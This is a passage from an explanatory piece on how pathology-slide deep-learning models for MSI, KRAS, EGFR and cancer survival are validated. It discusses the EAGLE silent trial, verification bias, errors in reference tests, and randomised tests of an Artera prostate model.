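The positive predictive value is 142.5 / 423, or about 34%, and the negative predictive value is 569.5 / 577, or about 99%. The laboratory would run 423 tests instead of 1,000 and miss seven or eight patients with unstable tumours, assuming the molecular test makes no errors. At MSIntuit's blinded specificity of 47%, the laboratory would run 593 tests.

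Whether this is a good trade depends on what the hospital does now. If it tests everyone, using the network saves 577 tests, but seven or eight people may miss out on immunotherapy or on learning that they have an inherited cancer risk. Echle and colleagues point out that many hospitals test only some of their patients because of the cost. A hospital that can afford 423 tests would find about 63 of the 150 unstable tumours if it picked patients at random, and about 142 if it used the network to pick them.

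### Mutations that the slides do not reveal well

The same methods do much worse on some other targets, including KRAS and NRAS, whose mutations make colorectal tumours resistant to drugs that block EGFR, a growth-signal receptor. Niehues and colleagues trained networks for five targets on one collection of British patients. In cross-validation, the AUROC was 0.94 for MSI and 0.82 for BRAF, but 0.67 for KRAS, 0.57 for PIK3CA and 0.52 for NRAS, which is close to chance. They called the results for the last three clinically insufficient and externally validated only MSI and BRAF, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.81.

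A shortage of examples might explain the results for NRAS and PIK3CA, since only 41 and 72 patients had those mutations. It is a poor explanation for KRAS, which was mutated in 555 patients, more than twice as many as had MSI. More likely, KRAS mutations change how the tissue looks less, or less consistently, than MSI does.

KRAS mutations have remained hard to predict in later work. *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues, 2025) used a newer type of network and patients from several American and European studies, but in its main external test the AUROC was 0.65 for KRAS, compared with 0.93 for MSI. In pancreatic cancer, *Deep Learning on H&E Pathology Images Predicts KRAS and TP53 Mutations* (2026) reports external AUROCs only a little above 0.70 for the best models. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based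 Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, still describes KRAS prediction as less mature than MSI prediction.

*Single‑center weakly supervised deep learning prediction of KRAS, NRAS, BRAF, and HER2* (2026) reports much higher AUROCs, 0.90 for KRAS and 0.94 for NRAS, but they come from cross-validation in 435 patients at one Chinese hospital. If NRAS mutations were as rare there as in the British collection, only about 12 of those patients had one. The network may have detected a signal that others missed, but until someone tests it at another hospital, the external figure of 0.65 is the better guide for KRAS.

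### EAGLE and the silent trial

Predicting EGFR mutations in lung cancer falls between predicting MSI and KRAS in difficulty, and these predictions have had the most thorough check so far. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, a model that predicts EGFR mutations in lung adenocarcinoma. Patients with an EGFR mutation should start on a drug that targets it, so doctors usually wait for the test result before treating. Full sequencing takes two to three weeks, so the laboratory at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, first runs a rapid DNA test that takes about two days. The rapid test misses some of the rarer mutations, and it uses tissue from lung biopsies so small that there may not be enough left to sequence.

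The researchers collected 8,461 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering and three other institutions, plus 519 from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They adapted an existing foundation model using 5,174 of the Memorial Sloan Kettering slides. The adapted model had an AUROC of 0.847 on 1,742 other slides from the same hospital. The AUROC was much higher for samples from the original lung tumour (0.90) than for samples from sites where the cancer had spread (0.75), so the researchers decided to use EAGLE only on samples from the original tumour.

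The overall external AUROC was 0.870, slightly above the internal figure. It was 0.870 at Mount Sinai in New York, 0.860 in The Cancer Genome Atlas, 0.808 in Munich and 0.772 in Gothenburg. The European groups were small. The total of 1,484 external images counts most of the Mount Sinai slides three times, because the researchers included scans from three machines.

EAGLE was meant to work alongside the rapid test, using two thresholds. The laboratory treats a tumour as unmutated if it scores below the lower threshold and as mutated if it scores above the upper one. Only tumours in between get the rapid test. All patients still get full sequencing where possible, because EAGLE cannot tell which EGFR mutation a tumour has, and different mutations need different drugs. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds on just under 400 earlier slides, all from original lung tumours, and chose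 three pairs, from strict to loose. They chose pairs that would make the combined procedure at least as accurate as the rapid test had been on 1,685 past patients, when 98.8% of its positive results and 95.4% of its negative results were correct.

In the silent trial that followed, from May to August 2024, software checked every hour for new lung cancer cases with molecular tests on order, fetched the slide and ran EAGLE. Doctors still used the rapid test and sequencing as usual. On 197 samples from original lung tumours, the AUROC against sequencing was 0.890. With the loosest thresholds, the laboratory could have skipped 43% of rapid tests, as the earlier slides had suggested. Positive results from the combined procedure would have been correct 98.4% of the time, and negative ones 96.3%. The strictest thresholds would have avoided 18% of the tests, less than the expected 25%. EAGLE's result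 was typically ready 44 minutes after the laboratory registered the case.

The trial rules out two sources of bias that a test on stored slides cannot. The slides did not exist when the researchers finished the model, so they could not have influenced it, and the researchers could not leave out awkward cases after seeing the model's results. EAGLE also had to work with the first section cut from each tissue block, as it would in practice. Most of the earlier slides were the last section, cut after the laboratory had taken its material for sequencing.

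The accuracy figures are rough, however, because the trial had only 197 patients. A rate of 98.4% amounts to about one wrong positive in 60. The trial also took place at the hospital that had supplied all the training slides, so although it was a strong test on new patients, it did not test whether the predictions hold up at other hospitals.

Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues later tested EAGLE independently on external patients in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (2026). Its AUROC was 0.83 on 1,759 patients in Boston and 0.81 on 339 in Europe, but much lower in Asian patients. DeepGEM, a rival model whose developers had reported AUROCs near 0.85, reached only 0.68 and 0.75. They also calculated that EAGLE could avoid up to 57% of rapid tests in Boston. But at that setting, EAGLE and the rapid test together would have caught only 84% of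 the mutated tumours, compared with 92% for the rapid test alone at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

### Why doctors must not see the output

For the molecular test to be an independent check, the developers have to be blinded to the reference results so that these can't influence the model, and the model's output has to be hidden from doctors and laboratory staff so that it can't influence the reference results.

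The recorded result of a molecular test depends partly on what people do, so a prediction can affect it even though the DNA in the tissue block stays the same. A doctor who sees a high score might order sequencing that the patient would not otherwise have had, or ask for a second attempt after a negative result. A doctor who sees a low score might not repeat a failed test. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a molecular pathologist also reviews each variant that sequencing finds, and a reviewer who knew the prediction might interpret a borderline result to match it. These effects would make the model and the test agree more often without making the model any better.

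In the EAGLE trial, doctors had ordered both molecular tests for every patient without knowing the score, so none of this could happen. But a silent trial cannot show what doctors would do with the prediction, or whether patients would be better off. Campanella and colleagues say that finding out would require a further trial in which EAGLE's results guide treatment.

### When only some patients get the reference test

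The check becomes harder to maintain once a hospital uses a model for triage. Suppose the laboratory tests only the 423 of the 1,000 colorectal patients whom the network flags. Every unstable tumour it finds will be one that the network flagged, so the network's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. The records will not show the seven or eight patients the network missed. This is verification bias, which arises when a patient's chance of getting the reference test depends on the result being evaluated, or on something linked to it.

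The laboratory can reduce the problem by also testing a random share f of the patients whom the network clears. If it simply pools all the tested patients, a network with true sensitivity s will appear to have a sensitivity of

s / (s + f(1 − s)).

With s at 95% and f at 10%, this is 99.5%. Specificity is distorted the other way, appearing to be 17% instead of 67%, because the laboratory tests all the false alarms but only a tenth of the correctly cleared patients. Counting each tested patient from the cleared group ten times gives the right answer on average, but a single sample can still be badly wrong. If the hospital tests about 58 of the 577 cleared patients, there is roughly a 45% chance that none of the missed tumours is among them, and it would then conclude that the network misses nothing. Since misses are rare, the hospital would have to test a large share of the cleared patients,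 or keep sampling for years, to measure them well.

Doctors' ordinary choices about whom to test can cause the same bias before any model is in use. In the PANProfiler study, 760 of the 3,884 slides from Leeds and 456 of the 510 from Wales had no MSI result, so Bass and colleagues could not score the software on them. If the Welsh doctors had mostly tested patients whose tumours already looked unstable, the remaining 54 slides would be a poor sample of Welsh patients. About 20% of those 54 were unstable, compared with 12.5% in Leeds. That would fit this explanation, but 54 slides are too few to say much.

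In lung cancer, reference results are probably missing for the cases where EAGLE is weakest. Campanella and colleagues report that up to a quarter of cases have too little tissue left for full sequencing after the other tests. Those patients have no reference result, so they cannot be used to evaluate EAGLE. Among patients who did have one, EAGLE tended to do worse on slides with less tissue.

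## How far can the molecular test itself be trusted?

The accuracy figures for these networks are only as reliable as the laboratory results they are based on. Laboratories have three main ways to test a tumour for MSI or the repair fault that causes it. Each measures something different, so their results can conflict even when nobody makes a mistake.

### What each test detects

Antibody staining shows whether the four repair proteins are present. They act in pairs, MLH1 with PMS2 and MSH2 with MSH6. A cell that loses MLH1 or MSH2 soon breaks down its partner, so most repair-deficient tumours lack a pair. But staining cannot show whether a protein works. According to Evrard and colleagues, about a third of MLH1 mutations produce a protein that doesn't work but still stains. *Testing for deficient mismatch repair and microsatellite instability* (Rüschoff, Schildhaus and colleagues, 2023)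 describes a 31-year-old man whose colon tumour stained normally for all four proteins but had unstable DNA. A mutation had cut off the last 40 of the 1,360 amino acids in MSH6, and the usual antibodies attach much nearer the start.

The DNA test that compares the lengths of five markers uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. The test detects damage caused by the fault, so it can find instability in a tumour like this one, but it can miss a real fault that has done little damage. If a tumour lacks only MSH6, for example, the related protein MSH3 can do part of MSH6's work, so the markers change less.

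Sequencing covers many more repeats. In *Characterization of discordance between mismatch repair deficiency and microsatellite instability testing*, Geurts, Zeverijn and colleagues (2024) sequenced the whole genome of each tumour and scored it by the number of small insertions and deletions in repeated stretches per million letters of DNA. They classed tumours that scored 4 or more as unstable. The unstable tumours had a median score of 93, so most were far above the threshold, but two tumours classed as stable scored 3.39 and 3.62. Sequencing also makes many errors in long repeats.

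The choice of test affects what a network learns. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* points out that a network trained on staining results predicts missing proteins, while one trained on PCR or sequencing results predicts unstable DNA.

### How often staining and PCR disagree

Published rates of disagreement between staining and PCR mostly run from 1% to 10%. *Discordance between immunochemistry of mismatch repair proteins and molecular testing* (Guyot d'Asnières de Salins, Tachon and colleagues, 2021) compared the two tests in 3,228 colorectal cancers from Poitiers and Paris. The people who read each test did not know the result of the other. *Concordance between microsatellite instability and mismatch repair protein expression in colorectal cancer* covers another 502 patients. The outlier is *Comparison of standard mismatch repair deficiency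 and microsatellite instability tests* (Nádorvári, Kenessey and colleagues, 2024), which found disagreement in 19.3% of 703 mixed cancers from Budapest.

| Patients | Tests disagree | Repair-deficient tumours (by staining) that PCR also found unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Poitiers, 1,085 colorectal | 2.3% | 225 of 244 (92%) |
| Paris, 2,143 colorectal | 1.2% | 251 of 264 (95%) |
| *Concordance* study, 502 colorectal | 1.6% | 64 of 72 (89%) |
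| Budapest, 543 colorectal | 18.0% | 65 of 157 (41%) |
| Budapest, 160 other cancers | 23.8% | 16 of 50 (32%) |

The overall agreement rate overstates how similar the tests are, because most tumours are normal on both. The tests disagree more often on the tumours that matter for treatment.

Many disagreements are mistakes. Experts re-examined the 25 in Poitiers, and re-reading or repeating the stains resolved 16. Pathologists had misread six stains, and in six more the antibodies had bound poorly. Two biopsies had given a different result from the surgical specimen. The last two tumours were mixed, with repair working in one part but not in another. After the experts had also checked the PCR results, only five disagreements remained. In a preliminary account of the same 25 cases, Evrard and colleagues had reported only seven reclassifications, so the number of unexplained cases seems to depend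 a good deal on how thoroughly reviewers check them.

The Paris laboratory had stained for only MLH1 and MSH2, so it could not detect tumours that lacked only PMS2 or MSH6. That explained nine of its 26 disagreements. In five others, tumour cells made up less than 10% of the PCR sample. PCR measures DNA from all the cells together, so with so few tumour cells, the normal lengths mask the altered ones. People also misread PCR results. *An unusual phenotype occurs in 15% of mismatch repair-deficient tumors* reports that, in a French series of 3,800 tumours, the laboratory had recorded two as stable although each had two unstable markers out of five.

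Other disagreements have biological causes. Rüschoff and colleagues break down the same French series by type of cancer. Among tumours that had lost a pair of proteins, PCR found no instability in 1.2% of colorectal cancers, 8.6% of endometrial cancers and 4 of 19 cancers outside the womb and digestive system. They also describe four patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited fault in a repair gene, who had several tumours each. PCR found instability in all four colorectal cancers but in only one of the seven other tumours, although all of them lacked repair proteins. In mixed tumours, the result can depend on where the laboratory takes the sample. *Unraveling the Heterogeneity of Deficiency of Mismatch Repair Proteins in Endometrial Cancer* describes one such tumour, in which the part without the protein had unstable DNA and the rest had stable DNA.

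The mix of cancers does not explain the Budapest figure, because the rate was 18.0% even in colorectal cancer. One reason for the figure is that Nádorvári and colleagues counted a tumour as deficient even if the stain was missing from only 10% to 90% of its cells. PCR found instability in three of those 49 tumours. But even among the 103 tumours that had clearly lost a pair of proteins, it found instability in only 61. Leaving out samples with less than 20% tumour cells barely changed the overall rate. A strict PCR threshold does not explain the figure either, because two unstable markers were enough, whereas the French laboratories required three.

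Nádorvári and colleagues suspect unidentified problems in how people handled the samples before testing, and most of the patients had been diagnosed at other hospitals. The selection of patients may also matter, because only 703 of 1,306 had both tests, and the panel of doctors who requested them may have done so when a case was puzzling. Another hospital can't safely assume that either the French or the Budapest rate applies to its own reference results. To find out how reliable those results are, it would have to run both tests on some of its own samples.

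### How a perfect model can look mediocre

Suppose that 15% of 1,000 tumours are unstable and a model classifies every one correctly. Researchers score it against a reference test with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 97%. These rates are made up but within the range that Evrard and colleagues give for five-marker PCR.

| | Reference: unstable | Reference: stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
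| Model flags (truly unstable) | 147 | 3 | 150 |
| Model clears (truly stable) | 25.5 | 824.5 | 850 |
| Total | 172.5 | 827.5 | 1,000 |

The model appears to have a sensitivity of 147 / 172.5, or 85%, and a specificity of 99.6%. Nearly all of this apparent shortfall in accuracy comes from the reference test's 25.5 false positives.

The 85% is the positive predictive value of the reference test, so it falls as the condition gets rarer. If 5% of tumours were unstable, the same perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of 63%. In the real data comparing staining with PCR, a network that always matched the PCR result but was scored against staining would have a sensitivity of 92% in Poitiers and 41% among the Budapest colorectal patients.

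In Shanghai, where staining classed 5% of tumours as deficient, Deepath-MSI reached 94.6% sensitivity against staining. If its errors were independent of the stain's, the stain wrongly marked at most about seven of some 2,100 intact tumours as deficient, a specificity of about 99.7%. Either the staining was that specific, or the network made some of the same errors.

### How shared errors inflate the score

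Suppose a model whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90% is scored against the same reference test, with 15% of tumours unstable. Its errors could be independent of the reference test's, or it could make every error the reference test makes plus some of its own.

| | True value | Apparent value, independent errors | Apparent value, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 78% | 93% |
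| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 93% |

If this model shared the test's errors, it would appear more sensitive than the perfect model, so developers who picked models by apparent sensitivity would choose the wrong one.

Poor tissue preservation could lead a slide-reading network to make the same errors as a stain. Geurts and colleagues describe a colorectal tumour in which a laboratory had read the stain as showing a loss of MSH6. When they looked again, even the normal cells had hardly stained, and the tissue had shrunk away from the tumour's glands, both signs of poor preservation. Such shrinkage can also be visible on an H&E slide, so a network trained on many tumours mislabelled in this way could learn to classify poorly preserved tumours as deficient. The stain would then appear to confirm those classifications.

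If researchers know the error rates of the reference test, they can calculate the true figures from the apparent ones. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) found seven methods of this kind. The simplest versions assume that the two tests make errors independently. In the shared-error case above, the calculation would give an impossible sensitivity of 108%, so researchers would know that something was wrong. If the tests shared fewer errors, the result could be wrong and still look reasonable. When no one has measured the reference test's accuracy, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity.

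### Retesting only the disagreements

When two tests disagree on a case, researchers often run a further test and take its result as the truth. *Microsatellite instability and intratumoural heterogeneity in 100 right-sided sporadic colon carcinomas* (Chapusot, Martin and colleagues, 2002) reports eight disagreements between staining and PCR. After the team analysed other areas of those eight tumours, the two methods agreed on all 100 tumours.

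Retesting of this kind can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. In the example with independent errors, the model and the reference test agree on 877 of the 1,000 tumours. Even if researchers settled the other 123 by tossing a coin, agreement would rise to about 939.

A better third test corrects only some of the errors. If it were perfect, the model with independent errors would have an apparent sensitivity and specificity of 90.3%, very close to the truth. The model with shared errors would stay at 93%, because no one would retest the tumours that both it and the reference test had got wrong. Any errors that remain after a perfect retest therefore count in the model's favour. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that experts generally advise against the method because of this bias. Researchers still use it. For example, in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus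 multiplex assay* (2026), they retested disputed samples for four respiratory viruses and accepted the majority result of three tests.

The third test may also resemble one of the first two. In *Evaluation of Micro Satellite Instability and Mismatch Repair Status*, Malapelle, Parente and colleagues (2021) tested 185 tumours with antibody staining and two DNA tests, Idylla and TapeStation. They used a third DNA test on the 27 tumours with conflicting results. It agreed with Idylla on 22 of them and with staining on 14, and they concluded that the DNA tests seemed to do better than staining. But a third DNA test can miss the same tumours as the first two, such as those with a repair fault that has changed few repeats. Sharing a method didn't guarantee agreement, though. The third test used all five of TapeStation's markers but matched its results on only 11 of the 27 tumours.

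Researchers can reduce the bias by also retesting a random sample of the cases where the tests agreed. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the published versions of this method reduce it enough.

### Estimating accuracy without a correct answer

Latent class models do without a correct answer altogether. They treat the true state of each tumour as unknown and estimate the accuracy of all the tests together from the pattern of their results. If a share π of the tumours is unstable, and two tests have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and specificities c₁ and c₂, the share of tumours positive on both is

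π s₁ s₂ + (1 − π)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂).

Similar formulas give the shares positive on only one test and negative on both. The four shares add up to 1, so one group of patients provides only three independent numbers, too few to find five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that adding a second group solves the problem if instability is not equally common in the two groups. The second group adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own π, which makes six numbers and six unknowns.

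The method requires each test to be equally accurate in both groups. Staining was probably less sensitive in Paris, which stained for two proteins, than in Poitiers, which stained for four. The two may therefore not be a suitable pair, even though PCR found instability at different rates, in 21% of tumours in one and 12% in the other.

Hui and Walter's formulas also assume that the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose that each test misses 10% of unstable tumours and wrongly flags 5% of stable ones, and that half of each test's errors are on tumours that the other test also gets wrong. The formulas would then give each test a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 97.5%, so both tests would appear to have about half their true error rates. These estimates would also fit the data exactly, so nothing in the results would reveal the problem.

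More elaborate models allow for overlapping errors. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which different assumptions about the overlap gave different accuracy estimates and still fitted the data well. Choosing between these assumptions requires outside knowledge of how the tests fail. A slide-reading network and a stain on the same piece of tissue are likely to share some errors.

### When treatment fails

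Patients with unstable tumours often receive immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that stop tumours from switching off T cells. These drugs do little against stable colorectal cancers, so a tumour that keeps growing during treatment is a reason to doubt the test result.

*Resistance to immune checkpoint inhibitors in colorectal cancer* (Normanno, Caridi and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 patients whose local laboratories had found MSI or deficient repair. In five of them, the cancer grew from the start of treatment, and when a central laboratory retested those five tumours, three were microsatellite-stable. In CheckMate-142, a trial of the checkpoint inhibitor nivolumab, central testing found that 14 of 67 tumours previously classed as unstable were stable. The CheckMate-142 result is weaker evidence of error, because the central laboratory used fresh biopsies taken at a different time, and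 a tumour with both stable and unstable areas could give either result.

Geurts and colleagues looked into the causes case by case in 121 patients with various cancers who had received these drugs because of a routine test result. Sequencing did not confirm instability in 13 of them. The cancer grew in 11 of those 13, compared with 25 of the 108 patients with confirmed instability.

Only three of the 13 patients had a misread or faulty stain. Six had tumours that lacked repair proteins but did not have clearly unstable DNA. In three others, the stain was probably right about the tumour sampled, but the patient had a second cancer. One man had two colorectal tumours, only one of them repair-deficient, and the other had spread to his liver. Geurts and colleagues could not explain the last case.

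Treatment failure is weak evidence that any one patient's tumour lacks instability, since 25 of the 36 patients whose cancer grew had confirmed instability. *Intrinsic resistance to immune checkpoint blockade in a mismatch repair–deficient colorectal cancer* describes a tumour with the typical molecular features of MSI that still grew during treatment. Conversely, two of the six patients with missing proteins but stable DNA benefited from the drug, so relying on the sequencing result would have denied them a treatment that worked.

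Doctors choose patients for these drugs by their test results, so treatment failure can expose false positives but not false negatives. A patient whose instability the laboratory missed usually gets another treatment, so no one finds out how the tumour would have responded to these drugs. Evrard and colleagues reported in 2019 that most trials of these drugs had begun to require positive results from both staining and PCR. That rule keeps out many misdiagnosed patients, but it would also have excluded one of the two who benefited, a man with mesothelioma whose PCR result was stable.

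## How are survival predictions checked against what happened to patients?

A survival prediction can be checked only once the patient's outcome is known. In some ways, that outcome is a better check than a molecular test. A date of death does not depend on how well a laboratory preserved or stained the tissue, so errors in the recorded date are unlikely to match the network's errors.

But outcomes take a long time to observe and, unlike the DNA in a wax block, they depend on treatment. They also depend partly on chance. Suppose half of a group of patients have a 10% risk of dying within five years, the other half have a 30% risk, and a model predicts each patient's risk exactly. Its AUROC would still be only 0.66, because most high-risk patients survive and some low-risk patients die. A modest score can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that nobody could have predicted much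 better.

### Scoring predictions when some outcomes are missing

Some patients withdraw from a study or move away, and others are still alive when it ends. Statisticians call these patients' survival times censored, because they know only that each patient lived for at least, say, two years. Leaving these patients out would make survival look worse than it was, since the data would include only those known to have died. Standard methods instead count each patient up to the date they were last known to be alive. This works only if leaving the study is unrelated to a patient's risk of death. If people stop attending because they are dying at home, the results will be too optimistic.

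The concordance index, or c-index, extends AUROC to survival times. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient who died earlier had the higher risk score. A pair is comparable only if researchers know which of the two died first. Take four patients, one of them censored:

| Patient | What happened | Model's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Died after 1 year | 0.8 |
| B | Left the study alive after 2 years | 0.3 |
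| C | Died after 3 years | 0.4 |
| D | Died after 5 years | 0.6 |

Four patients form six pairs. Everyone else outlived A, so all three pairs with A are comparable. The pair of C and D is also comparable, because C died first. B might have died before or after C and D, so the pairs of B with C and B with D are excluded. The model correctly gave A a higher score than B, C and D, but it incorrectly scored C below D. It ranked three of the four comparable pairs correctly, for a c-index of 0.75. The c-index uses the same scale as AUROC.

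Most studies also report a hazard ratio, which compares two groups. The hazard is the rate at which patients die at a given time, among those still alive. A hazard ratio of 4 means that patients in one group die at four times the rate of those in the other, which is not the same as four times as many deaths. If the ratio stays constant over time,

share surviving in the high-risk group = (share surviving in the low-risk group)^(hazard ratio).

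If 5% of the low-risk group die within five years, 19% of the high-risk group do. If 50% of the low-risk group die in that time, 94% of the high-risk group do.

A hazard ratio below 1 means a lower death rate. In *HistoAtlas* (Bannier, 2026), for example, a higher density of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) inside the tumour had a hazard ratio of 0.87 across many cancers. Bannier tested 5,623 such links between slide features and survival. At the usual 5% threshold, about 280 would look significant even if none were real. After a correction for this, 260 remained significant. Testing survival data in so many ways can easily turn up patterns that are not real, so a convincing test has to fix the model and the analysis in advance.

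### Colorectal cancer and mesothelioma

One early demonstration concerned mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. In *Deep learning-based classification of mesothelioma improves prediction of patient outcome*, Courtiol, Maussion and colleagues (2019) trained a network called MesoNet to predict survival from whole slides. Its predictions were more accurate than those of pathology practice at the time. The tiles that contributed most to the predictions were mainly in the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells, and showed inflammation and a mixture of cell types. The study drew on 2,981 patients, but the outside test had only 56, from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

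*Deep learning for prediction of colorectal cancer outcome* (Skrede, De Raedt and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test. The researchers trained ten networks on 828 patients with clear outcomes. A good outcome meant more than six years after surgery without a recurrence or death from the cancer, and a poor outcome meant death from the cancer between 100 days and two and a half years after surgery. The researchers used 1,645 patients with less clear outcomes to select the models and set thresholds, and another 920 for a preliminary test. They then wrote down their planned analysis before running the finished classifier on 1,122 participants in the QUASAR 2 drug trial, who came from 170 hospitals in seven countries.

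Patients whom the classifier put in the "poor" group died of colorectal cancer at 3.84 times the rate of those in the "good" group (95% confidence interval 2.72 to 5.43). After adjustment for how far the tumour had grown and spread, the ratio was 3.04 (2.07 to 4.47). This is good evidence that the slides contain information about survival not captured by standard staging.

The predictions were much less decisive for individual patients, with a c-index of 0.674. Skrede and colleagues also scored the classifier as a yes-or-no test for death from the cancer within three years, excluding survivors followed for less than three years. Of the patients who tested positive, 19% or 17% died of the cancer in that time (the positive predictive value), depending on whether an "uncertain" result counted as positive.

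The network later became a commercial product, Histotype Px Colorectal. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026) reports a hazard ratio of 10.71 between high-risk and low-risk patients for a system that combines the network with existing markers. Kleppe, Skrede and colleagues suggest in *A clinical decision support system optimising adjuvant chemotherapy for colorectal cancers* (2022) that avoiding chemotherapy in the low-risk group "might be safe". The QUASAR 2 results cannot establish that on their own. Every patient in that trial received chemotherapy, so a low death rate in the low-risk group might mean that surgery had already cured them or that the chemotherapy worked.

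Several of the more recent tests were in prostate cancer. The American company Artera makes models that combine features of biopsy slides with data such as age and blood-test results. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer* (2025), a statement from German radiation oncologists, summarises a test of one model on 318 men from a completed trial in high-risk disease. Men with higher scores had higher rates of distant metastasis, the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body (hazard ratio 2.33, 1.60 to 3.38), and of death from prostate cancer (3.54, 2.38 to 5.28). The score added information to the usual clinical risk factors. But this test again used stored slides, and it did not show which treatment would have helped the men who did badly.

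### Who will do badly, and who will gain from treatment

A prognostic model predicts how a patient will do. A model of treatment benefit, which oncologists call a predictive model, estimates how much better the patient would do with a treatment than without it. No one can observe this difference in a single patient, because each patient either gets the treatment or does not.

A prognosis can still be useful for choosing treatment if the treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. Skrede and colleagues make this argument for chemotherapy after bowel surgery, which they say reduces recurrence and death by about 20% in most well-designed trials. A patient with a 30% risk of dying would then gain about 6 percentage points, and one with a 5% risk about 1 point. They say the chemotherapy itself kills 0.5% to 1% of patients, so the second patient would gain almost nothing. The argument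 is reasonable, but it depends on the proportion being the same for patients with different slides, which a prognostic study cannot show.

Ordinary hospital records are a poor guide too, because doctors tend to treat the patients they are most worried about. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model predicts a five-year risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The drug is very unlikely to be causing the difference. More probably, people on medication had a history of high blood pressure that the model did not include.

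Studying only treated patients does not solve the problem. Arslan, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers*, trained networks to predict which patients would respond completely to particular drugs. Without similar patients who did not get the drug, we could not tell from even a perfect prediction how many would have done well anyway. van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, life support that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 were mainly meant to help doctors decide who should receive it.

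Random assignment removes this difficulty. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, treated and untreated patients with the same prediction should be alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded, so researchers can compare them directly.

### Hormone therapy for prostate cancer

*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) did this for drugs that block male hormones. Adding them to radiotherapy reduces the spread of prostate cancer, but they can cause hot flushes, muscle loss and sexual problems, and most men never develop metastases even without them.

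The model learned to estimate benefit from two earlier trials. All the men in one had received hormone therapy and none in the other had, so other differences between the trials could have distorted its estimates. The result is credible because the model was then tested on 1,594 men from a trial called RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Median follow-up was 14.9 years. The model and its threshold were fixed before this test. The statisticians who ran the test are described as independent, although both worked for Artera.

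| Model's class | Men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | Metastasis within 15 years, with hormone therapy | Hazard ratio for hormone therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (should benefit) | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45 to 0.90) |

Doctors would have to treat about 10 men in the positive group to prevent one metastasis, and about 200 in the negative group.

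The benefit was statistically significant in one group and not in the other, but that can happen by chance even if the drug works equally well in both, particularly when one group is small or has few metastases. An interaction test checks whether the two effects differ. Here the ratio of the hazard ratios is 0.34 / 0.92, or 0.37, and the published intervals imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.78 for it. That excludes 1, which would mean equal effects. In a preprint of the study, Spratt and colleagues give a p-value of 0.01 for the interaction.

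The trial also shows how much a prognosis depends on treatment. Among men who had radiotherapy alone, those in the positive group developed metastases at 1.93 times the rate of those in the negative group (1.24 to 2.98). Among men who also had hormone therapy, the ratio was 0.72 (0.39 to 1.34), so the positive group may have had a lower rate.

Two of the study's conclusions are less secure. Spratt and colleagues write that most men with intermediate-risk cancer did not benefit from hormone therapy, but the confidence interval for the negative group is wide enough to include a useful reduction in metastases. The study also found no sign that the model could identify men who would live longer with the drug (interaction p = 0.23 for overall survival). The researchers point out that 78% of deaths in the trial were from causes other than prostate cancer, which would hide an effect on deaths from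 the disease. That is a fair explanation, but a man deciding whether to accept months of side effects may care more about living longer than about avoiding metastasis.

Regulators have so far accepted the more modest claim, that the software can estimate a patient's prognosis. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN240068*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025, in a category for software that analyses images for prostate cancer prognosis. Artera announced it as the first AI software authorised to "prognosticate long-term outcomes" in prostate cancer that has not spread. On its website, Artera advertises that its test can also predict which intermediate-risk men will benefit from short-term hormone therapy, and notes that American treatment guidelines include it as a prognostic test. An FDA document likewise describes the company's breast cancer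 software as a tool for estimating the risk of metastasis after 5 and 10 years.

Later work has applied the approach to other treatment choices, with mixed results. Another Artera model is meant to identify men who need 28 months of hormone therapy instead of 4. AUANews' *ASCO 2023 Recap Personalizing Androgen Deprivation Therapy in Patients With High Risk* reports an interaction p-value of 0.04 in a randomised trial of the two durations. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than there is for the short-term model.

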